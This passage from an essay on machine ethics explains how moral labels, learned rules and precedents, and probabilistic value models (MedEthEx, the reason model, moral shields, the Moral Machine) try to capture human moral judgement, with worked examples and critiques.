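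Constructivists hold that moral truths are the outcome of a suitable procedure, such as an agreement that informed people would reach under fair conditions. The label is then evidence of what that procedure would produce, and it is stronger evidence the more closely the annotator's situation resembled the procedure. A judgement made after hearing the patient's side would count for more than one made in ten seconds for a few cents, and snap judgements could be wrong even if they were unanimous.

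Expressivists think an annotator who calls forced treatment wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than reporting a fact. Expressivism is a form of non-cognitivism, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists agree with error theorists that there are no moral facts. Error theorists conclude that moral statements are false, whereas non-cognitivists think people who make them aren't trying to state facts. For an expressivist, the label is direct evidence of the annotator's disapproval, and anyone who adopts a model's verdict is taking up an attitude of their own.

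Collecting more labels will not show which of these views is correct, because annotators could give exactly the same answers under any of them. A designer who pools labels from every society, or pays for slow judgements instead of quick ones, is therefore relying on an assumption that did not come from the data.

### Can attitudes be premises?

Expressivism seems to threaten the idea of a moral inference. Consider this argument:

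1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. Therefore, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is valid. Yet someone can accept the second premise without disapproving of lying, because "lying is wrong" appears there only as a supposition. If the meaning of those words is the disapproval they express, they seem to mean different things in the two premises. The argument would then rely on using the same words in two senses, like saying "this is a bank, and banks lend money" about a riverbank. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach.

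Simon Blackburn gives the main expressivist reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*, he takes the second premise to express an attitude towards other attitudes. Someone who accepts it approves of letting disapproval of lying lead to disapproval of getting one's brother to lie. Someone who accepts both premises but does not disapprove of getting the brother to lie has what Blackburn calls "a fractured sensibility". The reply is part of a programme Blackburn named quasi-realism, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) describes as an attempt to explain the apparently fact-stating features of moral practice by purely non-cognitivist means.

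Critics object that a clash of attitudes is not a contradiction. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is self-defeating to say, yet both halves could be true. If clashing attitudes were enough for inconsistency, "laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is" might wrongly count as a contradiction.

Expressivists also have trouble explaining negation. Fred may lack the belief that murder is wrong, believe that *not* murdering is wrong, or believe that murder is not wrong. If believing that an act is wrong is just disapproving of it, the first case is failing to disapprove of murder and the second is disapproving of not murdering, but no attitude is left for the third. James Dreier suggests that expressivists could fill this gap by distinguishing indifference, which is a settled attitude, from indecision. A dataset needs the same distinction, because marking an act "permissible"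 expresses a judgement that leaving the box blank does not.

Some expressivists appeal to minimalism about truth, the view that calling a sentence true does little more than assert it. Moral sentences can then be true, and a valid argument can preserve their truth in the usual way. Dreier objects by supposing that people say "Bob is hiyo", using an invented word, merely to get Bob's attention. "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" is grammatical, but nobody knows what it means, so good grammar and a known use for "Bob is hiyo" are not enough to give the conditional a meaning. Hybrid theories instead say that a moral sentence describes something as well as expressing an attitude. If a speaker disapproves of all and only acts that cause suffering, "wrong" could also ascribe the property of causing suffering, and the validity of moral arguments could rest on that descriptive content.

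None of these replies is generally accepted. But Blackburn's gives expressivists a reason to care whether a model's verdicts are consistent, because a person who adopted inconsistent verdicts would have clashing attitudes. It doesn't support the further claim that consistent verdicts match a moral fact.

### Noisy labels and shared mistakes

Anyone who thinks that moral questions have correct answers can treat labels as measurements with errors. Jury theorems, which describe how often a majority is right, also assume that there is an objectively correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind the theorems. Pluralists, who doubt that every moral question has a single right answer, would reject it for some questions.

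The Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem in 1785. If judges make independent errors and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority becomes more reliable as judges are added, and its chance of being right approaches 1. Suppose 101 judges are each right 60 per cent of the time. The probability that at least 51 are right is

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101,

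where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from 101. The total is about 0.98. On average 60.6 judges are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority is wrong only if the number falls about two standard deviations below average.

Independence is hard to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that judges who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and even distractions such as heat or noise. Moral annotators may also have similar upbringings, follow the same instructions and read the same misleading description of the case.

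Suppose that on 30 per cent of questions a shared bias makes each judge right only 40 per cent of the time, and that the judges' errors are otherwise independent. The majority of 101 judges is then right only 2 per cent of the time on those questions. If it is right 98 per cent of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 69 per cent.

| Number of judges | Majority accuracy without the bias | Majority accuracy with the bias |
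|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 69% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 70% |

Adding judges cancels out random errors, but it also makes the majority almost certain to follow the bias on the questions it affects. Accuracy therefore levels off at 70 per cent, the share of questions the bias does not affect. Replacing half of a very large panel with people who lack the bias would raise accuracy to about 85 per cent, because the average judge would then be right half the time on the biased questions, and so would the majority.

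The bias also changes how confident anyone should be after seeing a vote. Suppose two answers seem equally likely beforehand and the judges split 61 to 40. If their errors are independent, each vote in the margin of 21 multiplies the odds in favour of the majority's answer by 0.6/0.4, so the odds are 1.5²¹, or about 5,000 to 1. If the judges may share the bias, the odds are only about 7 to 3.

The votes do not show which questions the bias affects, because about 60 per cent of judges choose the right answer when it is absent and about 60 per cent choose the wrong one when it is present. A model trained on the majority labels would learn the biased answers too. Testing it on new labels from the same judges would not reveal this, because the model would score well for repeating their mistakes.

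### Separating values from errors

A similar ambiguity arises when a system tries to learn a single person's values. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each act in each situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adds a "planner", representing everything that turns the person's values into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the person's behaviour in every situation, then p(R) = π. An observer who knows π perfectly still has to infer both p and R.

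Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Suppose a carer accepts every refusal of treatment. Three explanations fit every act: the carer values autonomy and acts on that value, values nothing and accepts refusals out of habit, or detests accepting refusals and always does the most detestable thing available.

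When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and show that preferring simpler explanations does not help. The absurd explanations are among the simplest, because they require little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing the sign of the reward function in any sensible explanation, and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given, also produces the same behaviour with hardly any extra code. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a carer who values autonomy and usually acts on that value from one who values the opposite and usually fails to act on it.

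Their poker example is less artificial. Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These motives are exact opposites in this hand, yet each explains the call. People would normally find out which motive she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that anyone who interprets her behaviour in this way already assumes a lot about how people think.

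Labelling is also behaviour, so a label can reflect an annotator's mistaken beliefs as well as their values. An annotator who would override the patient's refusal of antibiotics may value health above autonomy, or may value autonomy more but mistake the patient's religious belief for an irrational fear. A model meant to learn the annotator's values should treat the label as reflecting those values in the first case and as an error in the second.

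Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones. They argue informally that a sensible explanation must contain a lot of detail about human biases. The mirror-image result does not need this conjecture, but it does assume a reasonable programming language. People interpret one another every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann do not think values are unknowable, but they conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

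Armstrong and Mindermann are only partly right to call their result an instance of Hume's problem. A person's reward function describes what that person values, which may not be what is morally right. A system that perfectly inferred a cruel person's values would still face the is–ought gap.

### Assumptions that make values identifiable

The usual remedy is to assume a particular planner. Many methods treat people as noisily rational, meaning that they choose better acts more often but not always. On the standard version, the probability of choosing an act is proportional to the exponential of its value. If a carer accepts a certain kind of refusal 88 per cent of the time and tries again 12 per cent of the time, and only the immediate value of each act matters, then

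value of accepting − value of trying again = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.

This determines the difference between the values but not their levels. If trying again is worth 0, for example, accepting is worth 2. The answer still depends on the assumed planner, because a carer who accepts refusals only to save time may value persuasion more.

When choices affect the future, an observer also needs to know what people expect to happen and how much they care about later results. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review the assumptions that economists and computer scientists use to obtain a unique answer. Researchers may assume that the reward function has a known mathematical form, or that one "anchor" act in each situation has a known value. They often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Watching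 people in sufficiently different environments can also help researchers obtain a unique answer.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise reports that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity, but this works only when the person's planner is known. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains even when the observer knows what a person would do in every situation. The choice of planner also matters in less extreme cases. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) finds that how much can be inferred about rewards from behaviour depends on how people are assumed to discount the future. The standard assumption is a constant rate, but people seem to fit a hyperbolic pattern better, in which the value they place on a reward rises steeply as it gets closer.

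Errors are easier to identify when the goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe research that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about their chances from where they aimed their serves. This inference was possible because a server presumably wants to win the game. There is no comparable agreement about what a moral judge is, or should be, trying to achieve.

Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. They also cite successes, including a model that was fitted to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. Such results are evidence that a model predicts behaviour well, but weaker evidence that it represents people's values correctly, because the mirror-image explanation makes the same predictions. Rawat and Rust add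 that relatively little work has tried to infer the rewards of people who reason imperfectly, which is the case that matters most for moral labels.

Asking annotators which of their judgements they consider mistakes would provide more information, but their answers would also need interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can alter how people assess their own values.

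## Learning rules and priorities from decided cases

A label such as "accept" records what someone would do about a patient's refusal, but not why. Some learned moral models recover part of the reason, either by turning labelled cases into rules that people can read or by learning from decisions that come with a stated reason. Anyone who disagrees with an answer can then look for the rule or priority that produced it.

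### How MedEthEx generalises

Anderson and colleagues based the duties in MedEthEx on three of the four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, and left the fourth, justice, for later work. On harm, a score of +2 means the act will probably prevent severe harm, and −2 means it will probably lead to severe harm that the carer could have prevented. On benefit, −2 means the other act would probably have improved the patient's life significantly. Carers answer questions about the case, and the program converts their answers into scores using knowledge that ethicists supplied.

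The program then subtracts one act's scores from the other's, and its learning method uses only these differences.

That method is inductive logic programming. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, describe it as a way of building logical theories from examples and background knowledge. They recommend it for machine ethics because examples are scarce in this field and it can learn from few of them, and because people can read and adjust the rules it produces. In MedEthEx, every training case supplies two examples. If accepting is better than trying again, that pair of acts is a positive example and the reversed pair is a negative one. The program looks for rules that are true of every positive example and of no negative one. It builds each rule around one positive example, then loosens the conditions as far as it can without making the rule true of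 a negative example.

The result is four rules. One act is preferable to another if the differences in its favour satisfy any row of this table:

| Learned from | Preventing harm | Improving life | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| antibiotic case | any | any | at least 3 |
| virus case | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| chemotherapy case | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| facial growth case | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

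Under the rules for the refusal dilemma, the carer should try again if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to some harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise the carer should accept the refusal.

Unlike any set of fixed weights, these rules fit the four cases, because they let a duty work as a threshold. No amount of harm changes the answer when accepting gains three points of autonomy, but a little harm is enough to change it when accepting gains only two.

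### Eighteen cases from four

The dilemma has 18 possible cases, since there are three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and a refusal that either is or is not fully autonomous. The learned rules accept all nine fully autonomous refusals. They give these answers for the nine doubtful ones:

| The treatment would | Not improve quality of life | Improve it somewhat | Improve it significantly |
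|---|---|---|---|
| prevent no harm | accept | accept (virus) | try again (facial growth) |
| prevent some harm | try again | try again (chemotherapy) | try again |
| prevent severe harm | try again | try again | try again |

Anderson and colleagues emphasise that four training cases were enough to cover the other 14, but most of those 14 answers follow from the training cases without sophisticated learning. If it was right to accept the refusal of antibiotics even though the patient would probably die, it is also right to accept a fully autonomous refusal with less serious consequences for the patient. This reasoning from harder cases to easier ones settles 16 of the 18 cases, including the four used for training. In the other two, the refusal may not be fully autonomous, and treatment would prevent some or severe harm without improving the patient's quality of life. The program answers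 "try again" in both because its method drops the condition about benefit when no negative example requires it.

Anderson and colleagues think the learned principle supports the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that the duty to avoid harm is stronger than the duty to do good, but this claim depends on one of these untested answers. A carer could treat the two duties alike and still agree with all four training cases by accepting every fully autonomous refusal and trying again after a doubtful one whenever the differences in harm and benefit add up to at least 4. This carer would depart from the learned principle in only one case, a doubtful refusal of treatment that would prevent some harm but bring no other benefit. No ethicist had labelled that case, so the four labels don't support Ross over someone who thinks the duties are equally strong.

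The nine answers about fully autonomous refusals also depend heavily on the ethicists' verdict about the antibiotic patient. If they had decided that the carer should try again with that patient, arguing from harder to easier cases would not have settled six of the other eight answers.

A rule covers a case if it gives an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Anderson and colleagues report no separate check of the 14 answers by experts, although they explain that further cases could confirm the principle or require changing it. They also hoped to try the principle on other dilemmas that involve the same duties, but the rules can fail there. If two acts have identical scores, the rule learned from the virus case makes each preferable to the other. This cannot happen in the refusal dilemma, because accepting the refusal always scores at least two points more on autonomy.

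### Who chooses the features

MedEthEx handles one kind of dilemma with a fixed list of duties. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson followed it with a general program that develops principles for any domain through a dialogue with ethicists. According to Alcaraz and colleagues, experts first decide which features of the domain are ethically relevant, then name the correct act in cases where those features conflict. Inductive logic programming then derives a principle about the features' relative importance.

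Anderson and Anderson checked the results with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the program's judgements with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with 123 of 140 judgements (about 88 per cent). This is better evidence than coverage, because the ethicists could disagree with the program. The test still measures agreement with ethicists, and experts had also supplied the features and the training verdicts.

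### Precedents with reasons

In common-law countries, a judge normally explains why one side won, and later judges must respect that decision unless the new case differs in an important way. The philosopher John Horty turned this practice into a formal theory, the reason model of precedent.

*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out its parts. A factor is a fact that favours one of two outcomes, and a reason is a set of factors that all favour the same one. A precedent consists of a situation, the reason for the decision and the outcome. Suppose a carer accepts a refusal because the patient is competent, although the patient will suffer slight harm. The precedent is

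({competent, slight harm}, {competent}, accept).

The carer ranks competence above slight harm by deciding this way. Later decisions must not imply a ranking that contradicts one already on record.

Suppose the next patient is also competent and faces the same slight harm, but has refused because of a long-standing religious belief, which is a further reason to accept the refusal. To try again, the carer would have to rank slight harm above all the reasons for accepting, including competence. Competence outweighed slight harm in the precedent, so the carer must accept the refusal.

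Another competent patient faces the same slight harm plus a severe one, the probable loss of a leg. Trying again because of the leg would mean ranking severe harm above competence. Accepting because of competence would mean ranking competence above slight and severe harm together. Neither ranking contradicts the precedent, which compared competence only with slight harm, so the precedent doesn't settle this case. The carer's decision becomes a new precedent and narrows the choice in later cases.

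The stated reason for a decision can matter as much as the outcome. If the carer accepts the religious patient's refusal and gives competence alone as the reason, the carer must also accept the refusal of a competent patient who has no religious belief and faces the same slight harm. If the carer gives competence and religious belief together as the reason, the decision doesn't settle that patient's case. In Horty's "result model", the reason always includes every factor that favoured the outcome, so the model settles fewer cases. Its reasoning resembles the argument from harder to easier cases that accounts for most of MedEthEx's answers.

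A record of reasons can also show whether someone who would override the antibiotic patient's refusal puts health above autonomy or has mistaken the patient's belief for an irrational fear. This helps only if people report their reasons accurately.

Ilaria Canavotto and Horty brought the reason model into machine ethics. In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) explains that a body of norms can grow one decision at a time as different people respond to particular circumstances, so nobody has to write a complete rulebook first. Canavotto's summary in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) mentions a robot childminder as a possible application. For example, one parent might let a child with a slight cold play outside because a friend is visiting. That decision would not settle what the robot should do if the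 child had a fever. The robot could ask whichever parent was at home and add the answer to its record.

### Limiting what an agent may do

Learned priorities can also restrict a machine that acts by itself. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions work best. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that earns its reward by delivering a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. If it keeps moving when someone is on the bridge, it pushes that person into the water. People also fall in on their own, and they drown if nobody helps them.

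Baum and colleagues give the agent a set of moral rules and an order of priority among them, using a logic developed by Horty. One rule requires it to wait if someone is on the bridge, and another requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning. A rule applies when its condition holds, unless a higher-priority rule requires something incompatible. The agent works out its obligations and removes every move that would violate them, a filter Baum and colleagues call a "moral shield". It then chooses among the remaining moves in the usual way, by expected reward.

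The two rules conflict when someone blocks the bridge and the only way to reach a drowning person is across it. If the agent has not learned a priority, it picks one of the rules at random. Suppose it picks the rule to wait. The shield then removes stepping onto the bridge from the agent's options, and the agent stands still while the person drowns. A moral judge, who may be a human observer, reports that the agent should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent adds the rescue rule if it did not already have it and ranks it above the rules it followed this time, so it will attempt the rescue next time.

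This form of correction is natural for people, who often tell each other what they should have done and why. But the agent starts with no moral rules, so it ignores drowning people until someone objects. It may then need another failure to learn what to do when rules conflict. Such mistakes harm no one in a simulation, but a real robot would need some rules before anyone deployed it where its mistakes could hurt people.

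Baum and colleagues distinguish acts that the agent's own reasons support from acts that the actual balance of reasons supports. The shield can guarantee only that the agent's own reasons support its acts. If a judge taught the agent to prioritize deliveries over rescuing drowning people, the agent would act wrongly even when it followed its priorities perfectly.

Dargasz (2025) built a first working version in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. It treats the ban on pushing people as a limit on the agent's moves and trains the agent separately to carry out rescues. In initial tests, the agent learned reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. Dargasz also compares the design with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives an agent separate rewards for moral and practical goals, and takes the comparison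 as evidence that the design is promising. The judge in these tests was a program with fixed rules, so they show that the agent can learn from consistent corrections, but not that people would provide them.

Dargasz suggests that an agent is arguably reasoning soundly when it pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Many people would reject the priority it gives to rescue, since the push endangers a second person. Because the priority is explicit, they can find it and object to it. If a network had learned the same behaviour from rewards alone, they might notice the problem only after seeing it push someone.

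The example also shows a weakness in how the agent generalises. "Someone is on the bridge" is true whether there is one person or five, so a priority learned from a case with one person also applies to a case with five, unless someone adds a new fact and a rule about it. Dargasz discusses the approach's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem. In the reason model of precedent, by contrast, four more people could count as a further factor, and the earlier decision would then leave the five-person case open, but only if someone had included the number of people among the factors.

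### When people allow an exception

Everyday rules have many exceptions that nobody has listed. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) studies the rule against cutting in line. A deli customer can probably skip the line to replace a dropped spoon or to get only a glass of tap water, but probably not to get a soda, even if the soda would take no longer to serve than the water.

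The researchers recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. They assigned each participant to scenarios about a line in one of three settings, which were a deli, a bathroom and an airport security check. There were 25 scenarios in total. Participants said whether it was acceptable to cut in each scenario. They also estimated how cutting would affect the person who cut and the people waiting, how likely the situation was, and what would happen if people were always allowed to cut for that reason. Half answered these questions before giving their verdicts and half afterwards. The order made no detectable difference to the verdicts.

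If people applied the rule against cutting in line to everyone, they would reject every request. If they applied it only to customers who wanted the main service, such as buying food at the deli, nearly everyone would accept certain requests and reject the rest. Instead, the share who allowed cutting varied widely between scenarios. The verdicts were most strongly related to the evaluation of what would happen if such cutting were always allowed. The benefit to the person cutting had little influence.

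The researchers then built a layered model in which the setting and the reason for cutting affect a participant's evaluations, and those evaluations affect the verdict. In the simpler of two versions, the model divides the answers to each evaluation question into four bands, from low to high, and records whether most people in each band allowed cutting. To predict a new participant's verdict, it finds the band for each of that person's evaluations except the benefit to the cutter, then takes a majority vote across those bands. The usual verdict in that setting breaks any tie.

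The researchers compared this model with standard classifiers by dividing the data into five parts and testing each method on each part after training it on the other four. Both versions of the model predicted verdicts slightly better than XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. They did much better than a single support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples by the widest possible gap. The researchers ran the standard methods with default settings, so careful tuning might remove the small advantage over XGBoost.

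A more serious limitation is that the model does not recognise new exceptions by itself. It keeps a separate record for each reason for cutting in line, so it can predict what another person will think about a dropped spoon if it has that person's own evaluations, but it has no record to use for a reason that was not in the study. The study still gives a good account of how people weigh exceptions, though Awad and colleagues are clear that they are describing what people think is right, not what is right.

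### Reasoning by analogy

MoralDM, an earlier program, can judge a new scenario by its resemblance to an old one. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes the program, which is designed to reproduce people's answers to dilemmas from psychology experiments. In one dilemma, diverting a food convoy would save 1,000 refugees but cause 100 others to die. Most utilitarians would divert it, but the participants tended not to.

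The program has hand-written rules for such cases, and it also compares each new scenario with every scenario it has already solved. It gives more weight to shared relations, such as "this act causes those deaths", than to shared details, so it can match the convoy to a choice about moving road-safety money from an area where it saves 50 lives a year to one where it would save 200. Its solution to that case was to leave the money in place, so by analogy it leaves the convoy alone.

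Dehghani and colleagues tested MoralDM on 12 scenarios. Its answers matched the participants' in 8 scenarios using rules alone, and in 11 using analogy, with or without the rules. For example, no rule covered the possibility that Israelis might regard their land as something they could not trade away, but the program found a similar scenario about a nature reserve. In a separate test, as the analogy component's library of solved cases grew, it gave more correct answers (again, those that matched the participants') and failed to answer less often. Its share of wrong answers did not fall, staying between about 18 and 25 per cent.

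### What people still have to supply

A moral adviser is more useful if it can leave a case open. When a classifier always returns a verdict, a carer can't tell when the examples don't decide the matter. The reason model shows the carer when this happens and which conflict needs a decision. MedEthEx's inferences are less cautious, as its answers about harm without benefit show.

Caution can leave many cases unsettled when there are many factors. Suppose there are ten possible factors on each side, and a carer accepts a refusal for one reason despite three opposing factors. This precedent settles the cases that include the same reason and none of the other seven opposing factors. If every combination of factors is possible, that is 1/2 × (1/2)⁷, or one combination in 256. Real cases are not spread evenly over the combinations, so a few precedents about common situations could settle a much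 larger share of them, but would often leave unusual patients' cases unsettled.

All these systems also depend on people to decide which facts to record. Dehghani and colleagues had to encode 8 of their 12 scenarios by hand because their language software could not translate them. A missing fact can make a reasonable rule give bad advice. Suppose a carer has already tried five times, without success, to change the mind of a patient whose refusal is doubtful. MedEthEx does not record earlier attempts, so if the patient's understanding has not improved, the scores are the same as before and the program recommends another attempt. The rule is easy to read, but a carer would notice this fault only by thinking of a fact the rule leaves out.

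Even a complete list of facts may not be enough if holism of reasons is true, because the reason model assigns every factor permanently to one side. A long-standing belief that usually supports accepting a patient's refusal might count against accepting it if the patient's family had instilled the belief by threats. Alcaraz and colleagues allow for such effects by adding "undercutters", which cancel a reason, and "modifiers", which weaken or strengthen it. Someone could instead define a new factor, such as "a long-standing belief formed without threats". Both remedies work only for complications that people have thought of.

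Past decisions must also be consistent. If one carer accepts a refusal because competence outweighs slight harm, and another tries again in an identical case because slight harm outweighs competence, the record ranks each reason above the other and gives the next carer no reliable guidance about that conflict. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research, and plan to avoid it at first by having a program supply the corrections. The problem could be common, since participants in the study of cutting in line disagreed about many ordinary requests. Anderson and colleagues avoided inconsistency by training MedEthEx only on dilemmas where ethicists agreed about the correct act. This protects the learned principle from contradictions, but gives the program no examples of the dilemmas that divide the experts.

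## Estimating values and blame with probability models

When two carers decide identical cases differently, a system that learns strict rules ends up with a contradiction. A probability model can use both decisions because it treats each as uncertain evidence of how much people value things such as health and autonomy. Such models assume that people usually, but not always, choose the act they value most, and use Bayes' rule to infer values from choices. Some also estimate how much blame a person deserves for a bad outcome.

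### How much one person counts to another

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) gives a mathematical account of how children could learn to weigh different people's interests. Adults rarely state the principles behind their decisions, and most of the decisions a child sees involve family or members of the same group. Yet children grow up able to judge cases about strangers.

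The account starts with a number for each person's welfare. A completely selfish person's utility is simply their own welfare. The utility of someone who also cares about others is

U = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × Σ (α × welfare of each other person).

Here γ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much other people count overall, while α varies by person and sets how much each of them counts. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a recursive utility calculus because one person's utility includes other people's utilities.

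The account derives α from six principles, because children who had to learn a separate α for everyone they met would know nothing about how to treat a stranger. Each principle concerns a kind of relationship: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (with particular people who cooperate with one another) and indirect reciprocity (within a wider cooperative community). A person gives each principle a weight. The α for an individual is the sum of the weights of the principles that apply to that individual, plus any special attachment, and γ is 1 minus the weight on self.

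Suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on her in-group and 0.1 on all people. A cousin in her in-group has an α of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5, and a stranger outside it has an α of 0.1. Ann can give up 2 units of welfare so that one of them gains 10. Helping the cousin changes Ann's utility by 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5. Helping the stranger changes it by 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = −0.5.

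Ann is noisily rational, so the probability that she chooses an act is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how consistent she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the best act every time. At β = 1 she has an 82 per cent chance of helping the cousin and a 38 per cent chance of helping the stranger.

### From choices back to weights

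A learner who sees only Ann's choices can reverse this calculation with Bayes' rule. In this hierarchical model, each person's weights come from a normal distribution centred on their group's average, and the learner estimates that average along with the individual's weights. Watching one member of a group therefore provides some information about the rest.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. The learner saw up to 2,000 decisions, most of them by its own kin and group. It quickly inferred the values of those agents but remained much less certain about the other group. The simulated agents chose by the same equations the learner used to interpret them, so the result shows the inference would work if people chose this way but is not evidence that they do.

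A learner who knows other people's weights still has to decide which weights to adopt. In this account, learners move their weights towards those of people they value, such as a parent or an admired leader. They also adjust their weights to fit their feelings about individuals. Huckleberry Finn, for example, becomes attached to Jim, a runaway slave, and can make his values fit that attachment by giving more weight to people outside his own group.

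In one set of simulations, the agents began by caring mainly about kin and their own group. When a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, impartial values became dominant after three generations. When agents formed attachments mostly to those they met often, this took about ten generations. When agents did not adjust their values to fit their feelings, their values changed little or not at all.

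The same process can also narrow a person's concern. In other simulations, hatred of one individual led a learner to give less weight to whole classes of people, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that a demagogue can be as influential as a saint. Nothing in the equations distinguishes progress from decline. A machine that learned its values this way would need good people to learn from, and someone other than the machine would have to choose them.

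### The Moral Machine

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Richard Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the hierarchical approach to real judgements from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the child and two adults inside. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 3 million people in over 180 countries.

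The researchers describe each outcome by who survives. Their list has 24 entries, which cover 20 kinds of character and facts such as whether pedestrians are crossing on a red light. They convert these entries into 18 more general features, so that saving a female doctor counts towards both "female" and "doctor". A respondent gives every feature a weight, and the value u of an outcome is the sum of each weight multiplied by the number of survivors with that feature. The choice rule is

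P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(swerve) − u(stay))).

Suppose that swerving saves a child, staying on course saves an adult, and the outcomes are otherwise the same. Let w be the extra value a respondent places on saving the child. For simplicity, assume that w can only be 0, 1 or 2, and that all three values are equally probable at first. The respondent faces two such dilemmas and saves the child in both.

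| Extra weight on the child | Chance of saving the child | Probability at first | After one choice | After two choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.237 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.333 | 0.346 | 0.343 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.497 |

The average estimate of the weight rises from 1 to 1.18 after the first choice and to 1.34 after the second. Two choices leave a lot of uncertainty, so information about other people is very useful.

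Suppose other respondents from the same country have mostly favoured children, so the starting probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 instead. After the same two choices, the average estimate is 1.68. If the respondent had saved the adult both times, the estimate would be 0.70, compared with 0.30 from equal starting probabilities. The hierarchy makes estimates for typical people more accurate, but it also makes unusual people look more typical than they are until they have made enough choices to correct the estimate.

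### What the hierarchy gained

To test the model, Kim and colleagues drew samples of between 4 and 128 people from 10,000 respondents. They fitted the model to each person's first eight judgements and predicted the other five. For comparison, they used one model with a single set of weights for the characters, another with a single set for the general features, and a third that estimated each person's weights without using anyone else's answers.

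The hierarchical model improved as the sample grew, but the third model did not, since other people's answers had no effect on it. The hierarchical model's advantage over the third model measures the gain from sharing information between people. However, the researchers treated every random sample as one group, so the test supports pooling people's answers but not the further idea that countries or cultures have distinct norms that the model can recover.

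Kim and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with the time that 1,727 American respondents took to answer. People tended to answer more slowly when the predicted probability of swerving was close to 0.5, which suggests that the model can identify dilemmas people find hard. This probability is the chance that a respondent chooses to swerve, so it doesn't measure whether swerving is right.

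Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, worried that people treat the Moral Machine as a game, and applied the same method to a laboratory study in which 201 people completed a series of dilemmas in a virtual car. The model predicted 82 per cent of decisions. Its accuracy depended on the starting assumptions, and improved when Sivill relaxed the one that people's values cluster tightly around a group norm.

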